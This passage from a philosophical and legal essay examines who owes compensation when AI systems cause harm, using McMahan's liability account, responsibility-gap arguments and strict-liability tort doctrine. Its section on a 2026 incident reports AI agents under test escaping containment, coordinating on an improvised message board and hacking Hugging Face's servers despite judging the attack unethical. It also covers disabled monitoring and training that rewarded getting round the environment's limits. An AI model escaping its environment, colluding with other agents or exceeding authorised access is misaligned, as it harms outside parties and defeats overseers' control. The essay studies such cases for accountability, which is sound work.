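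### Whether the system is itself responsible

If an AI system lacks the self-control and capacity for rational choice that McMahan requires of a responsible agent, it resembles a nonresponsible threat, such as a man whom a villain pushes off a cliff. On McMahan's view, that man keeps his right to life. Unless AI systems also have rights, nobody needs to show that a system is liable before switching it off.

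We must then ask whether any of the people behind the system are liable, and it may turn out that none of them are. A villain is responsible for the threat from the man on the cliff, but the man falling down Otsuka's well is there because of a tornado, so there is no one behind him who could be liable. The developer is liable only if it meets McMahan's conditions itself, in which case it is like the careful driver and the system is like her car.

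A developer can be liable without posing the threat itself. In a case from *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop in time and must either hit them or swerve into a man on the footpath. The students hardly endanger anyone, but the paper argues that they should bear the risk because they recklessly created a situation in which somebody had to. It reaches a different verdict on three marathon runners who end up in front of a car because of misleading signs, since they could not have known that they had left the closed route.

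If the system is instead a responsible agent, the case of the official suggests that its responsibility would add to the developer's rather than replace it. The torturer and the official are both responsible for the torture. Courts sometimes hold that another person's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, but McMahan's account has no general rule of this kind.

The system's responsibility could still affect who should pay first. McMahan's 2011 list of factors includes whether other people are more responsible. The man who attacks his former boss should pay the hospital bill before the gunsmith does. If he has no money, the cost must fall on the gunsmith, the victim or both. On McMahan's reasoning, the gunsmith should bear some of it because she is slightly responsible and the victim is not. Many people will doubt that a lawful seller owes anything for someone else's crime. A responsible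 AI system might also owe payment first, but it owns nothing, and deleting it would not repair any damage. McMahan's argument is more convincing for the developer than for the gunsmith, because the developer has helped to shape the system's behaviour.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm compares the users of self-driving cars to managers, who share responsibility for what the people working for them do. *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* endorses his view. The comparison applies at least as well to a developer running its own agents. Employees are responsible for what they do, but a firm whose delivery driver damages a fence cannot reject the fence owner's claim merely because the driver made his own decisions.

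There is also a practical reason to reject the idea that a system's responsibility replaces its maker's. If it did, a company could reduce what it owed by building systems that were better at making their own choices, and these might also be the systems that outsiders had most reason to fear.

### The responsibility gap

There is a different argument that nobody may be responsible at all. Its best-known form is in Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible because they can know what it will do and control it. But some machines learn from experience, so even their makers cannot predict their behaviour. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold people responsible for behaviour they cannot control, and concludes that nobody is responsible for a growing class of harms. He calls this a responsibility gap.

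In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. Sparrow compares blaming them for its choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not choose the target either. We cannot meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

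Sparrow's comparison with parents resembles the example of the murderer's mother, and it has the same weakness when applied to programmers who did much more than create the machine. The programmers' warning is also an awkward defence, because it shows that they foresaw the danger. It might shift responsibility to an officer who knew about the danger and used the aircraft anyway, but that would leave no responsibility gap.

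Matthias's argument depends on how much control a person must have to be responsible. The careful driver cannot predict her accident or control her car once it veers. If McMahan is right that she is liable, then controlling whether to take the risk is enough. The same disagreement arises over self-driving cars. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that an owner whose car crashes did nothing different from other owners and was unlucky. *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* replies that an unlucky owner may be blameless but still liable.

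This reply closes the gap only for people who accept that liability does not require fault. Others must accept that the victim bears the loss when everyone involved acted reasonably. Even on McMahan's account, there may be nobody to blame or punish. That matters for Sparrow's example, because people who learn of a massacre want to hold someone to account, and compensating the families would not satisfy them.

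Other philosophers deny that there is a gap or that it is a problem. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new kinds of technology. This is plausible for some of the ways we hold others responsible. We can ask an AI agent to explain a mistake and expect it to behave differently next time. But we cannot get compensation from it, so Tigard's argument leaves open who should pay.

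John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that we should sometimes welcome these gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious moral loss, and letting a machine decide can spare people that burden. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. The argument works best when some terrible outcome is unavoidable, and it gives us no reason to welcome a gap when a machine causes an avoidable harm.

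Trystan Goetze, in *Mind the Gap* (2022), accepts that the designers of an autonomous system may not be to blame for what it does, but argues that they are still morally entangled with it and should take responsibility on its behalf. A parent does something similar when she apologises and offers to pay for a neighbour's window that her small child broke.

Goetze's view has an advantage over McMahan's because it could apply even when nobody could have foreseen the harm. But it faces the same difficulty as the appeal to the lorry driver's regret. Goetze's argument gives designers a duty to come forward, but we need a further argument to show that anyone may make a reluctant company pay.

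### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, published an independent investigation.

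OpenAI had taken precautions meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, so on Burri's test it cannot easily claim that this kind of danger was unforeseeable. One of the independent investigators published an essay on Planned Obsolescence called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but an event can be surprising and still foreseeable, as the careful driver's accident was.

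OpenAI also had specific warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. A security team made repairs and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI's summary comes close to admitting fault when it says that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report that Axios quotes says only that they "could have".

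None of these warnings concerned an attack on another company. But OpenAI knew that the agents had hacking skills and had already reached the internet without permission, so it could easily have foreseen that outsiders might be in danger.

OpenAI also controlled much of what made the attack possible. It ran the tests without the full set of safeguards it uses for the public, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The test itself also contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

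The training most clearly distinguishes OpenAI from the murderer's mother. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, the agents increasingly tried to get round the limits of their environment, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what the model did in July. The independent investigators did not examine the training, so we have only OpenAI's word for this, though a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

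Unlike the official who argued for torture, OpenAI did not encourage the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions clearly told the agents to solve each task in one specified way. OpenAI was more like an employer whose handbook forbids cheating but whose bonuses reward it.

The agents' own part is harder to assess. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because of a general inclination to help other agents. Some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". An early report by Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating.

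This looks like evidence of rational choice, but there is also evidence of poor self-control. One agent objected to doing unauthorised harm, then dropped its objection when another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise computer systems in the same test more than a hundredfold. People's behaviour also depends on their surroundings, but rarely to this extent. We should also be cautious about the transcripts, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them and warned that the resulting summaries might be too charitable.

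OpenAI's responsibility does not depend on whether the agents were themselves responsible. If they were not, the question is whether OpenAI was, since it trained them, gave them the task and could have stopped the test. If they were, OpenAI still contributed to their behaviour in ways the mother did not contribute to her son's.

An objective justification is also unlikely. Testing whether a model can hack may protect many people, but the test did not have to endanger Hugging Face. If OpenAI had run its monitoring software and stopped the test when the alert came, it could have learned much the same thing without the break-in.

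This makes the incident an imperfect test of McMahan's account, because OpenAI may have been at fault. A commentary for lawyers on Mondaq argues that OpenAI's deliberate choice to switch off safeguards, in an environment that turned out not to be secure, begins to look like a failure to take reasonable care. If so, OpenAI can be liable on the culpability account too. The two accounts would differ only if the company had monitored the agents and acted on every warning, and the agents had still broken out. OpenAI would then still owe Hugging Face something on the responsibility account, because it chose to train and test a system with a known potential for this kind of harm.

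In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the next organisation in this position may find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that security experts expect more of these break-ins because nobody can predict every move of an advanced AI system. Matthias gives a similar reason for thinking there is a responsibility gap. But anyone who expects more break-ins already foresees the kind of harm, which is enough for McMahan's test.

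### Who bore the loss

Hugging Face suffered most of the attack's known damage outside OpenAI. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained access to the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and to an account on another service. None of these parties had a say in whether the test went ahead. The Mondaq commentary quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls this "a classic externality", meaning a cost that an activity imposes on people not involved in it.

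OpenAI had costs too. Its investigation used 3 million hours of computing time, which experts told Forlini was worth between $4 million and $15 million. But some of this may have come from its existing research budget, and the investigation did not compensate anyone for the damage. OpenAI also damaged its own systems and delayed its research. These losses do not reduce what it owes to others, just as a driver who hits a parked car cannot subtract the cost of her own repairs from the other owner's bill.

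Forlini adds that the law is unclear about whether the agents are separate entities or an extension of the company. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems. The moral argument supports the same conclusion, since treating the agents as separate would leave Hugging Face to bear the loss unless OpenAI was also liable.

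Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On the responsibility account, a lack of malicious intent affects how much OpenAI owes, but not whether it owes anything. TechSpot reports that Delangue is not suing but has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build cybersecurity tools.

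Most of the benefit from that request would go to people whom the attack did not harm, so it is not straightforwardly a claim for compensation. Liability for the break-in could justify making OpenAI pay for the damage, but a contribution to the whole field would need a separate argument, perhaps that OpenAI should help reduce a danger it continues to create. Delangue can choose not to enforce Hugging Face's claim, but he cannot waive the claims of the Modal customer or the user of the other service.

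## How the law treats dangerous activities that it permits

A company that has broken no law and taken every care may still have to pay for the damage it does. English and American courts have long made people pay for accidents involving reservoirs, explosives and wild animals without asking whether they were careless. This kind of strict liability is the closest legal counterpart to McMahan's account, but it covers only a few activities. It does not cover driving, and it is uncertain whether it would cover training a frontier AI model.

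### Taking the rough with the smooth

Strict liability is easiest to defend if people are responsible for the results of their choices even when they are not at fault. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, Honoré (1998) argues for this view, called outcome responsibility, by comparing action to a bet. A motorist who sets out from Oxford for Glasgow will probably arrive safely, but this depends partly on the roads, other drivers and luck. If she accidentally runs someone over and he dies, she has killed him, although she only meant to drive to Glasgow. She stakes only her credit, whereas the gamblers in Otsuka's argument stake their immunity from being killed.

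Honoré thinks that people cannot claim responsibility when things turn out well and disclaim it when they turn out badly. In his view, those who control a situation they may benefit from must also accept the risk of a corresponding loss, which he calls taking the rough with the smooth. He applies this to businesses as well as individuals, and quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett: "I take responsibility for anything I make and then inflict upon the general public." If an AI company's model discovers a drug, the company will want the credit even though nobody there knew which molecule the model would find, so it can hardly disown the model's accidents by saying that nobody there predicted them.

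This does not yet establish a duty to pay, since Honoré thinks an apology is sometimes enough. In other cases you owe more than that. If you unavoidably trip a stranger, for example, you should apologize, help her up, and take her for treatment if she needs it.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (1992), in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, sorts the arguments for a duty to repair into three types:

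- Restitution: the injurer has something that belongs to the victim and must give it back.
- Allocating a loss: somebody has to bear the loss, and it is better for the person who caused it to bear it than the victim.
- Voluntary action: a person who chooses to act takes on certain duties if her action injures someone, including a duty to compensate.

Restitution suits the case of Feinberg's backpacker, who burned the cabin owner's furniture to keep warm, but not most accidents, since a driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg gains nothing to give back. McMahan combines the other two arguments in his case against the careful driver. Perry observes that either argument can support strict liability or liability only for fault, and he finds every existing version flawed or incomplete.

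Goldberg and Zipursky (2014), in *Tort Law and Responsibility*, credit Perry with an impressive attempt to apply Honoré's idea to tort law. But the principle of repair that Perry defends in 1992 requires fault, so someone can take outcome responsibility seriously and still think that the careful driver owes nothing.

Adams (2014) gives a reason to go further in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*. He points out that it is often right to risk an outcome that would be wrong to choose. A company may be right to release a useful model that has a tiny chance of shutting down a hospital, but it would be wrong to release the model in order to shut the hospital down. If the hospital does shut down, the company has made a reasonable decision but caused an outcome it had no right to choose. Making the company pay lets it take the risk without leaving the hospital to bear the cost.

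Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, calls it almost undeniable that people can owe compensation under English private law without being morally culpable. A nervous beginner who does his best at the wheel may still drive worse than the law demands. He then has to pay, though few people would think him blameworthy. A careful driver meets the standard, so a court could make her pay only by dropping the standard of care altogether, as it does for blasting.

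### The reservoir and the mine

The classic case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Rylands had a reservoir built on his land. The water broke through into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded Fletcher's coal mine next door. The engineers and contractors had been careless, but they worked independently, so Rylands was not responsible in law for their negligence. He still had to pay for the damage, even though he was legally entitled to build a reservoir.

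The judges explained this in different ways. Blackburn, in the lower court, said that Rylands had brought onto his land something that "will naturally do mischief if it escape". Lord Cairns, in the House of Lords, called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land. The legal scholar George Fletcher finds neither explanation adequate in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Blackburn's test would also cover water in a pipe and fire in a fireplace, but he would hardly have made every householder strictly liable for them. Cairns came closer, since the reservoir exposed local miners to a danger that was not part of their way of life.

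Fletcher proposes that people should pay for harm from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks greater in degree than, and different in kind from, those the victim imposes in return. Rylands's reservoir could flood the mine, which posed no such risk to him. If he had built in textile country, among other people's mills, dams and reservoirs, the neighbours would all have threatened one another with floods, and Fletcher thinks Rylands would not have been held liable.

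He explains the ship that battered a dock during a storm in the same way. The ship endangered the dock far more than the dock endangered it. If two sailors had tied their boats to a single buoy, each would have risked scraping the other's hull, and neither would have owed the other anything. Similarly, a pilot whose plane crashes into a house must pay without proof of fault, because houses do not endanger planes. But after a mid-air collision, a pilot has to pay only if someone was negligent, because all pilots expose one another to that risk.

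These verdicts rest on the principle that everyone is entitled to roughly the same security from harm. Society may need some people to impose unusual risks, so a court need not forbid them, but someone injured by more than her fair share of risk should receive compensation. Fletcher contrasts this with an approach that weighs a risk's benefits against its drawbacks and leaves the victim to bear the loss whenever the risk was worth taking. He also allows excuses, since it may be unfair to hold someone liable for a danger he could not have known about. Such an excuse would protect McMahan's man with the phone.

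Most people a frontier model could endanger are like the miners, since they do not train such models. Two frontier developers are more like two pilots. If one developer's agents damaged another's servers, and both companies routinely ran similar agents, Fletcher's principle would require the second developer to prove fault. If no fault could be proved, the same accident could therefore give a hospital a claim but not a rival developer.

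### Why careful drivers do not have to pay

Fletcher's principle explains why motorists do not owe one another compensation for accidents that are no one's fault. They all impose the ordinary risks of driving on one another, and a motorist has to pay only if she adds to those risks by driving negligently. Under strict liability, each motorist would risk paying for someone else's injuries instead of her own.

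Reciprocity explains the pedestrian's position much less well. In a footnote, Fletcher imagines a motorist running down a pedestrian who is walking to his own parked car. The pedestrian is about to impose the same risk on others but is not yet doing so, and Fletcher is unsure whether the risk counts as reciprocal. A blind man who will never drive has a clearer complaint, because he bears the dangers of other people's cars all his life without exposing them to similar dangers. By Fletcher's standard, the law seems to treat him unfairly when it makes him prove that the driver was careless.

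McMahan concedes that his careful driver would not be liable in tort law if she merely injured the pedestrian. He thinks the law would be closer to our sense of corrective justice if it held her liable. But he does not claim that the law ought to change, because he thinks lawmakers also have to consider consequences. Strict liability might deter people from driving for frivolous reasons, which he would welcome, but it might also have bad effects, which he does not explore.

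McMahan and Fletcher disagree about reciprocal risks. When one careful driver's car veers towards another's, McMahan thinks the driver in danger may defend herself, although both took the same risk. If the driver whose car veered is liable to be killed before the collision, it would be strange if that driver owed nothing for the other's broken arm after it. McMahan qualifies his view, saying that risk-takers are responsible for the consequences "unless others also contribute to the outcome through their own risk-imposing activities". So perhaps the drivers should share the cost of the broken arm, since the injured driver was also driving.

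### Six factors, then two conditions

American judges often consult the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of case law that courts may follow or reject. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" and therefore subject to strict liability. The study site Fiveable summarises them roughly as follows:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property;
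2. a likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. an inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care;
4. how uncommon the activity is;
5. how unsuitable the activity is for its location;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Judges weigh the factors together, so even a very dangerous activity may not be subject to strict liability. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, Justice Pearson thought that a high risk of great harm was not enough by itself. He would have refused strict liability in that case even if reasonable care could not have eliminated the risk.

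Training and release differ in how likely they are to hurt outsiders. Training a model on stored text, with no connection to other computers, seldom endangers anyone. The risk rises if the developer lets the system run code and pursue tasks during testing, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face. Releasing a model to millions of people makes some harm almost certain, though most of it will be minor. A sceptical judge could deny that the risk of serious harm is high, but would find it harder to deny that the harm could be great.

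If reasonable care would have prevented an accident, the victim has good grounds for calling the developer negligent. If not, some risk remained that care could not remove, which favours strict liability. The developer can still argue that this remaining risk was slight, since one accident does not show how likely it was.

Very few companies train frontier models, so training is uncommon. Using the models is a different activity. A woman who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't expose anybody to the dangers of training a model that can break into computers. A developer would be confusing its customers' activity with its own if it argued that training counts as common because many people use the models, much as nearly everyone uses electricity though few companies run power stations.

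Location mattered a great deal in Rylands's case because his reservoir was above old mine workings. It matters less for software that can reach a hospital on another continent, and moving the data centre to a remote area would not make the model safer. The nearest equivalent to location is whether an agent is tested on an isolated machine or on one with internet access.

A developer's best argument under section 520 is probably that AI is valuable to the community, but that is a better reason to allow the activity than to make its victims bear the losses it causes.

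The Restatement (Third) no longer treats value to the community as a factor. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, calls the old test "spongy and indeterminate" and welcomes its replacement, which requires that the activity create a significant risk even when everyone uses reasonable care and that it be uncommon. Section 20, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, requires the risk to be "foreseeable and highly significant".

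Frontier training more easily meets section 20's requirement that the activity be uncommon than its requirement that the risk be highly significant. A judge who accepted an estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe over a hundred releases might well call the risk highly significant because the harm would be so great, but a judge who was 99.999% sure that AI would never cause a catastrophe might not. Whether strict liability applied would then depend on the size of the danger, which experts dispute. McMahan requires only a foreseeable risk, which can be very small, so his account could make a developer liable in cases where section 20 would not.

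Because this form of strict liability covers only uncommon activities, a dangerous activity can become exempt by becoming common. The Restatement's commentary, which Simons quotes, explains the exemption by saying that "the many" impose the risks on each other, and adds that people worry less about an activity once it is common and normal. If thousands of companies trained powerful models, each could claim that training was now common, even if the danger to everyone else had grown. Shavell (2024) thinks the exemption is a serious mistake because it covers every common activity that is dangerous. He would make strict liability depend only on whether an activity is dangerous, and believes that this would reduce the toll of accidents.

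Negligence law requires people to be careful, but it gives them little reason to engage in a dangerous activity less often. A driver who pays only for accidents she causes carelessly can ignore the risk that remains when she drives well. If she had to pay for every accident she caused, she might walk to the shop instead. Likewise, a developer that had to pay for every accident its model caused would have a reason to consider whether to release the model at all, as well as how to release it safely. Simons notes that courts in negligence cases find it hard to decide whether someone should have engaged in the activity.

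### Sleeping bears and biting dogs

Even if training a frontier model counts as abnormally dangerous, the developer would not have to pay for every harm that followed. The Restatement (Second) illustrates the limit with a tame bear. If the bear mauls someone, its keeper must pay, however careful he was. If it escapes, falls asleep on a dark road and is hit by a careful motorist, the keeper has to pay only if he was negligent, because a collision is not the kind of harm that makes bears dangerous to keep. Similarly, a developer might be strictly liable if its model attacked a water company, but not if a sign fell off its data centre and dented a neighbour's car.

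Section 20 also applies only to physical harm. An AI agent that flooded a village by opening a dam's gates would clearly cause physical harm, but one that copied a company's private code might not, even though the loss could be larger. McMahan's account has no such limit, because a theft can wrong its victim without damaging anything physical.

Customers may have less protection than strangers. Simons reports that strict liability does not cover a person who approaches a dangerous animal or activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit". A man mauled by a tiger he had paid to stroke would have to show that its keeper was careless, while an injured passer-by would not. On this rule, a firm that used a frontier model to cut its costs could find it harder to recover damages for harm the model caused than a hospital that had never used it.

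The rules on pets suggest a less sweeping way of treating AI. Keeping a dog is common and only mildly dangerous, so owners are not strictly liable for all harm done by ordinary dogs. But an owner who knows that his dog is dangerous is strictly liable for harm that results from that danger, even if keeping the dog was reasonable. A court could treat most AI models like ordinary dogs and reserve strict liability for a model that tests had shown to be dangerous, for example because it tried to escape its limits. This would spare the makers of spam filters from strict liability. But it might discourage companies from looking for dangerous behaviour, unless courts also imposed strict liability on companies that should have tested and did not.

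### When a criminal uses the model

Many of the worst harms people fear from AI involve a criminal who deliberately uses a model, whereas no one chose to flood the mine in *Rylands*. Under the Restatement (Second), a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity remains strictly liable even if an animal, a force of nature, or someone else's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct contributes to the harm. vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) explains that the Restatement takes no position on whether strict liability still applies if the other person acts intentionally.

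Honoré believes that later interventions limit which consequences count as part of our own action. This is sensible when the intervention has little to do with the original danger. If a thief steals a delivery van and uses it in a bank robbery, the van's owner has not taken part in the robbery.

Excusing a business because someone else caused the harm is less convincing when the possibility of misuse is what makes its activity dangerous. Suppose a quarry stores dynamite near a town. Theft is a danger as well as accidents, so a rule that excused the quarry whenever somebody stole the dynamite would ignore much of the risk. The same applies to a model that can help people make a biological weapon. The criminal should pay first, but he will rarely have enough money to compensate a city.

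An AI agent's own decisions raise a similar problem. A developer could argue that its agent intervened intentionally, as a criminal does. But the Restatement leaves open the effect of a third *person's* intentional act, and a court would first have to accept that the agent was a separate person. Even then, the risk of the agent making harmful decisions would be one of the main reasons for calling the activity dangerous.

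### What an injured person has to prove

According to Gabriel Weil, a law professor, a victim in the United States would currently have to prove negligence. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a longer article, he says he is highly confident in his account of existing law and that other legal scholars contest it only at the margins. His proposals for changing the law are much more controversial.

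Negligence may be hard to prove. A victim must identify something that the developer should have done differently, and most of the evidence will be in the developer's records. Blasting creates a similar difficulty, because an explosion may destroy the evidence that the charge was too large. Some judges have cited this difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Simons considers it a weak reason, since a court could instead require the defendant to prove that it was careful. He is right about companies that were negligent, but shifting the burden of proof would not help someone injured by a careful developer.

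Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a tiger. A victim would then have to show that the activity caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless.

American law also imposes strict liability for products, but as Fletcher describes it, this requires an unreasonably dangerous defect, so it is less strict than the rule for blasting. If a kettle explodes because of a faulty seal, the buyer need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but she must show that the kettle was defective. A product liability claim against an AI developer would raise the questions of whether a model is a product and what would count as a defect in one. For example, a model that follows a criminal's instructions exactly may be working as designed.

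European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Claims based on product defects would leave the same moral problem in Europe as in America. If a developer has taken every care and its model has no defect but still injures a stranger, the responsibility account favours compensation, while a rule about defects does not.

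### A trillion-dollar harm and a $50 billion company

Strict liability works well only if the company can pay. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. The remaining $950 million falls on other people.

This affects how much the company will spend on safety. If a safeguard cost $200 million and halved the risk, it would be worth buying from society's point of view, because it would prevent $500 million in expected harm. But it would save the company only $25 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would not buy it. Strict liability would not change this calculation, because the company would go bankrupt before it had paid a tenth of the damages.

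Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would not be feasible. Human extinction, for example, would leave no courts and no one to compensate. He proposes combining three measures, listed in Harvard Law School's announcement of one of his talks, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026): strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

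Insurance helps because an insurer that may have to pay will charge more for a dangerous model. Suppose the law required $200 billion of cover. A premium that matched the risk would be $200 million, and halving the risk would save the company $100 million on the premium and $25 million on its own exposure. The total saving of $125 million is still less than the safeguard costs. The safeguard would save the company money only if the required cover exceeded $350 billion. Insurers are unlikely to offer that much for a risk with no record of past claims, and no policy would pay out after human extinction.

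Punitive damages are payments beyond compensation for the victim. Weil would use them to make a company pay for catastrophic risks after a smaller accident, while it still has money. Suppose the same release also has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident through a similar failure. To make the company face the missing $950 million of expected harm, a court would have to award $19 billion in punitive damages on top of compensation, because 5% of $19 billion is $950 million. If the $200 million safeguard halved the chances of the accident and of the catastrophe, it would now save the company about $500 million, so the company would have good reason to buy it.

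The calculation depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1%, the court would have to add $95 billion, which is more than the company is worth. The scheme would not cover a disaster that came without warning.

The award also depends heavily on guesses about the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the appropriate award in the original example would fall from $19 billion to $1.9 billion. Experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten, and a judge or jury would have to choose among them after hearing evidence from a company with billions of dollars at stake.

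### Preventing the accident without preventing the catastrophe

Weil acknowledges that his scheme could encourage companies to prevent smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a patch that stopped the $100 million accident but left the catastrophe as likely as before would save the company about $955 million. The public would lose an early warning and gain very little safety. Weil calls this a potential Goodhart problem, in which people improve a measure without improving what it was supposed to measure.

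He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. In a reply on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says the formula should put heavy weight on how closely the two are linked. If an agent caused damage by evading its monitors, better monitoring might prevent both similar accidents and something much worse. If a chatbot gave someone bad advice about mushrooms, preventing similar mistakes would do little to reduce the uninsurable risk, so the punitive damages should be small or zero.

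This is the right principle, but to apply it a court must work out how a precaution against one event would affect the probability of another that has never happened. Engineers may be able to judge this reasonably well in the example about evading monitors. Many accidents will fall between the two examples, and companies will have a strong incentive to argue that theirs are closer to the one about mushrooms.

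Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role than Weil does, arguing that it should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. But the prospect of paying later does little to restrain a company that underestimates the danger or is about to run out of money, whereas a regulator can require precautions in advance. The two approaches are compatible, and we have reason to want both when a company faces a trillion-dollar risk.

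### The cost to innovation

A developer may object that strict liability would prevent useful work. Suppose a release would produce $3 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm, and the company would receive $500 million of the benefits as profit before paying for accidents. Society would gain $2 billion overall, but a company that had to cover all the expected harm would lose $500 million and would probably cancel the release.

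This drawback is greatest when a company gives away much of what it produces. But leaving victims to bear the harm is a poor way to secure the benefits. If blasting a tunnel would help a region but crack the walls of six houses, the region can pay the builder enough to cover the repairs instead of leaving the six families to pay for them. A government that thinks a model is worth $3 billion to the public could likewise subsidise its safeguards or help fund compensation.

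The objection also assumes that we know the benefits exceed the harm. Strict liability is useful partly because we often do not know this, and a company that has to pay for the harm has a reason to find out. If the release in the example had produced only $800 million in benefits, not going ahead would have been better, but a company that kept its $500 million profit and paid for none of the harm would have gone ahead anyway.

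The responsibility account supports the parts of Weil's proposal that make a careful company compensate the people its model injures and require it to carry insurance. It is fair to require someone who takes a risk that may leave her owing money to make sure she can pay, just as many places require drivers to carry insurance. The $19 billion in punitive damages is harder to justify. The victims lost only $100 million, so the punitive damages go far beyond compensating them, and the company took every care, so it does not deserve punishment. Collecting the money might deter other companies, but this one is not responsible for the threats they pose. A government would need a separate argument for charging a blameless company so much more than the damage it did, perhaps that people who impose grave risks should pay for imposing them, much as they might pay a tax on pollution.

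## What developers could be made to bear, short of force

McMahan holds the careful driver liable to be killed only because she and the pedestrian cannot share the harm and killing her would save him. An AI company, by contrast, can share most of the burden of a dangerous model with other people, and injuring its staff would not make anyone safer. The responsibility account therefore supports placing burdens on developers, but it does not support using force against them.

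### Harms that people can share

In a 2011 reply to the philosopher David Rodin, McMahan explains why a victim must give up a finger if this spares a minimally responsible person total paralysis. When somebody has to suffer a harm, the ideally just distribution gives everyone a fair share of it. If that isn't possible, people are liable to whatever distribution comes closest.

Suppose one of two people must suffer a fixed harm, and the first is 90% responsible for their predicament and the second 10%. Ideally, they would divide the harm in the same proportion. Since they cannot, the first person is liable to all of it. But she then suffers more than her fair share, and McMahan thinks the second person owes her compensation for the extra 10% if he can later provide it.

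Liability is much easier to divide when it is paid in money. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage to a hospital that had ignored a warning about the flaw the agent exploited. If the developer is 90% responsible, it should pay $9 million. If a court makes it pay the full $10 million up front, because that is the quickest way to reopen the wards, the hospital should later pay back $1 million.

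The case of a hospital that did nothing wrong is less clear. McMahan thinks that losing a finger is the victim's fair share in the paralysis case, even though the victim bears no responsibility and is not liable to lose it. A developer that took every care might therefore ask the hospital to absorb part of the loss. But the lost finger spares the other person something far worse, whereas each dollar the hospital absorbs saves the developer only a dollar. McMahan says that fair shares may depend on whether the total harm is fixed. It also seems fairer to ask the model's paying users to contribute than to ask the hospital it harmed.

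### Why nobody at an AI company is liable to force

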